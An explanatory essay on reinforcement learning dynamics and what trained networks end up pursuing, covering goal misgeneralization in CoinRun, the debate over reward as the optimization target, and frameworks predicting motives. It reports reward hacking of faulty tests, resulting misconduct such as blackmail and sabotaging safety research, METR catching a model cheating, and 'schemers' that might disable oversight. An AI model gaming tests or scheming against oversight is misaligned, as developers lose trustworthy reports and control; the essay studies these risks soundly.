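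Suppose action A pays 1 and action B pays 2, and an untrained network chooses B once in a million trials. The reward-optimal policy is to choose B every time. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), the research group Geodesic derives how a simple network of this kind learns. Each action has an adjustable number, and a higher number makes the action more probable. On average, training changes the number for action a in proportion to

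π(a) × [r(a) − r̄],

where π(a) is the action's current probability, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The part in brackets is the action's advantage. B's advantage is almost 1, but training multiplies it by one millionth.

If the network instead learned from text in which B always came next, the change for B would be proportional to 1 − π(B), which is almost 1 at the start. The table shows the average course of learning for both kinds of training with the same step size.

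| What the network learns from | Initial probability of B | Steps until B's probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 in 10 | about 7 |
| Reward | 1 in 1,000 | about 500 |
| Reward | 1 in a million | about 500,000 |
| Text in which B always comes next | 1 in a million | about 7 |

Real training uses a limited number of trials. In 100,000 trials, there is a 90% chance that B never occurs. If it doesn't, every trial gives a reward of 1, so no action does better than average and the probabilities don't change. Even after a million trials, there is a 37% chance that B has never occurred. In Geodesic's model, training with exact averages always reaches the best policy eventually, so the obstacles are training time and chance. A forecaster needs to know what the network did before reward training as well as which actions get the most reward.

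Recent experiments show how much a model's starting point can affect the result of training by reward. *Player-1* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that learned to play games. In 100 steps of reinforcement learning, its success rate in Minecraft rose from 12.67% to 16.67%. A version that had supervised training first rose from 17.67% to 51.67%. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), two versions of a smaller model began with similar rewards and similarly varied choices, then diverged when trained on the same reward. Two versions of a larger model ended with similar rewards, but one still varied its choices more.

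### What the network will pursue

People also disagree about what a network will do after long training on a reward. Some expect it to do whatever scores highest. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". If the scorer has a fault, maximizing the score may mean exploiting that fault. In 2016, for example, OpenAI reported that an agent playing a boat-racing game circled to collect bonus points and never finished the race.

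Geodesic gives a version of this argument for a model that can either solve 80% of its tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or use an exploit on all of them, for an average reward of 1. If the model starts out equally likely to try either, it learns the exploit. If the exploit starts out rare enough, the model first learns to solve the tasks honestly, but with enough further training it switches to the exploit. Making the exploit rare at the start therefore only delays it, although training may end before the switch.

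Others expect a network to acquire a goal of its own that only correlated with reward during training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They used the term mesa-optimization for cases where a network learns to search for ways to achieve some objective. This objective could differ from the one the network's designers specified, as long as pursuing it worked well in training.

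Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a network might learn such a substitute because it is simpler than the intended goal or because it provides more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objected to treating reward as a trained agent's goal. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the agent acts on the resulting habits. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing information about trash when the reward comes, so training strengthens its tendency to find trash and put it away. If the robot later discovers how the button works, its training will not have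 strengthened any tendency to press it.

Turner had two replies to the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for reward. First, the theorems proving that some learning algorithms reach the reward-optimal policy assume that the agent tries everything. A person can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and never take it, so the drug never reinforces anything. Second, selection for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it in training. If the goal in training is always the only red object, agents that pursue red objects do as well as agents that pursue reward. This is the same underdetermination that occurs when networks with equal training loss behave differently.

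According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer known as Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The answer depends on the algorithm, because a program that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward is designed to maximize reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning this way. Developers commonly use these methods on language models, so the essay still covers an important case.

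Language models raise a different difficulty for Turner's argument. His robot knows nothing about reward when training begins, but a language model has read about rewards, graders and tests. It may therefore already do some reasoning about how to score well, which training can strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed the effect of pretraining. He has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He is right that reward is not by definition a trained agent's goal, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model seeks it.

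### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The player gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The coin was at the right-hand end of all 100,000 generated training levels. In test levels with the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

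An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that could not see the coin got it 55.50% of the time, and an ordinary agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. That difference may have come from the ordinary agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

To test whether the agents were heading for the wall at the end of each level or just running right, Langosco and colleagues also made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and continued right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The network's value estimates therefore didn't match its behavior, and neither matched the reward its designers had chosen.

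In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When Langosco and colleagues reversed this ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

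In each experiment, agents trained from different random seeds behaved consistently, so one agent's behavior would have been a good predictor of the others'. This was not true of the BERT copies, which differed in how they handled swapped subjects and objects. But Langosco and colleagues did not derive the agents' wrong goals from a formula. They expected substitute goals to be simple or to provide frequent feedback, and several goals often fit that description.

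Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from failing. Their method tests whether an agent's path is better predicted by assuming that it is trying to reach some location or that it follows an arbitrary rule, such as always turning left at a wall. This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a hypothesis that one can test with Bayes' rule. In a small grid, the method gave paths to the wrong place a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for the paths of an agent that had only memorized a route and got lost. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that their experiments do not show mesa-optimization, because an agent can behave this way without any internal search.

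In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. An agent that simply ran right on those levels would have missed only about 0.9% of the available reward, assuming it still got the coin about 55% of the time. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level also produced agents that could find them elsewhere. The maze task required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner, and the agents kept relying on its location until it was varied over quite a large area.

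### Exploiting the scorer

Agents in CoinRun did badly on the intended reward once the coin moved. A model that exploits a faulty scorer, by contrast, scores well by doing something its developers did not want. A forecaster who knows about the fault can predict the exploit, but may not be able to predict what else the model will learn.

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit the scoring of programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by reasoning about harmful goals and sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to pass the tests without solving the problems. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned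 to exploit the tests did so almost every time.

Jose and Stastny then scored the models for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combined results from automated conversations and two scenarios, one in which the model could blackmail someone and one in which it could frame a colleague. Misconduct rose as the models began to exploit the tests, with final scores of 0.25 to 0.36 across five training runs. Models that never learned to exploit the tests showed no such rise.

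In another condition, models were told during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. They still learned to exploit them, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had not. The reward was the same in both conditions, so it cannot by itself explain the broader misconduct. Jose and Stastny attribute the misconduct to the model's existing association between cheating on tests and being misaligned. Such instructions may not always help, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

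They also tried to change the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented such exploits as useful to developers. The model then approved of exploiting tests when asked, and defended this view in debates. But after reward training, its misconduct scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than any of the five scores from runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. The model's statements about exploits before reward training therefore poorly predicted how training on them would affect it.

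Exploits also complicate the measurement of ability. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out as cheating. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

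| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The cheating fits the forecast that a model will do whatever scores highest only if the score comes from the automatic checks in the tasks. METR normally gives no credit for cheating, so a model that maximized METR's final score would have avoided cheating wherever METR could detect it. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Its evaluation doesn't show whether the model was seeking a high score or repeating methods that had worked in training.

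### From selected behavior to motives

Turner's robot and the CoinRun agents show why a forecaster might need to know a network's motives, which the simplest objective-based predictions leave out. A December 2025 post proposed a "behavioral selection model" for predicting which motives training will produce. Its follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, recommends asking which patterns of thought lead a model to act in ways that cause training to preserve those patterns.

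Several kinds of motive pass this test. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or wants training to select it. A "schemer" behaves well in training because it wants influence later for some other long-term purpose. A "kludge" has several narrower aims that led to reward in training, such as passing tests or pleasing the user. When they perform at their best, all three behave identically in training. After deployment, a schemer might try to disable human oversight if it had the chance, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

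The behavioral selection model adds candidate explanations to the simple optimum, which allows some predictions for off-distribution inputs. Wurgaft and colleagues also started from candidates, comparing memorizing and generalizing predictors, but they could calculate each candidate's output. The behavioral selection model describes its candidates in words, and a requirement that all of them meet can't determine which one a model will have.

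Geodesic's model suggests that the outcome of reward training depends on which motives are present beforehand. Suppose a network fails at a task 90% of the time, succeeds 6% of the time because it wants to help the user, and succeeds 4% of the time because it wants a high score. Both motives earn the same reward when they lead to success, so they have the same advantage, but training strengthens the more common one faster. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, helpfulness accounts for 91% of attempts and score-seeking for 8%. If the initial shares were reversed, the final shares would be too, and the reward would rise in the same way.

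When the number of trials is limited, the outcome also depends on chance. If the two motives start out equally common, the one that happens to produce more early successes is likely to dominate, so even someone who knew the exact starting shares could predict only probabilities. Geodesic cites one experimental demonstration, in which Barzdukas and colleagues built models with known mixtures of behavior and found similar dynamics. Geodesic presents its own simulations as aids to intuition and says they do not prove that language models learn this way.

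*Physics of RL* (2026) considers when reasoning about reward will win out over habits specific to each task. Its mathematical model includes how well each approach works at first, how quickly it improves, and how far the improvement carries over to other tasks. As a simplified example, suppose that training on a task strengthens the habit for that task by 1 unit. It strengthens reasoning about reward by only 0.2 units there, but also by 0.05 units on every other task. With N tasks, reasoning about reward gains

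0.2 + 0.05 × (N − 1)

units on each task. This equals the habit's gain when N is 17 and exceeds it with more tasks. The post therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The simple optimum could not yield this prediction, since both approaches can earn full reward.

The author has not tested the prediction and calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that learning to do a task directly doesn't help a model do it by reasoning about reward. The prediction also depends on reasoning about reward carrying over between tasks at least as well as the alternatives. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, probably carries over well too. However, the author reports that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in real models without anyone intending it.

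All of these models treat training as the source of a network's motives. The follow-up on behavioral selection concedes that a network's own reflection may matter more than training, and that motives may keep changing after deployment as AI systems communicate and retain memories. If motives do keep changing, a forecast from the training objective would become less reliable the longer a system had been in use.
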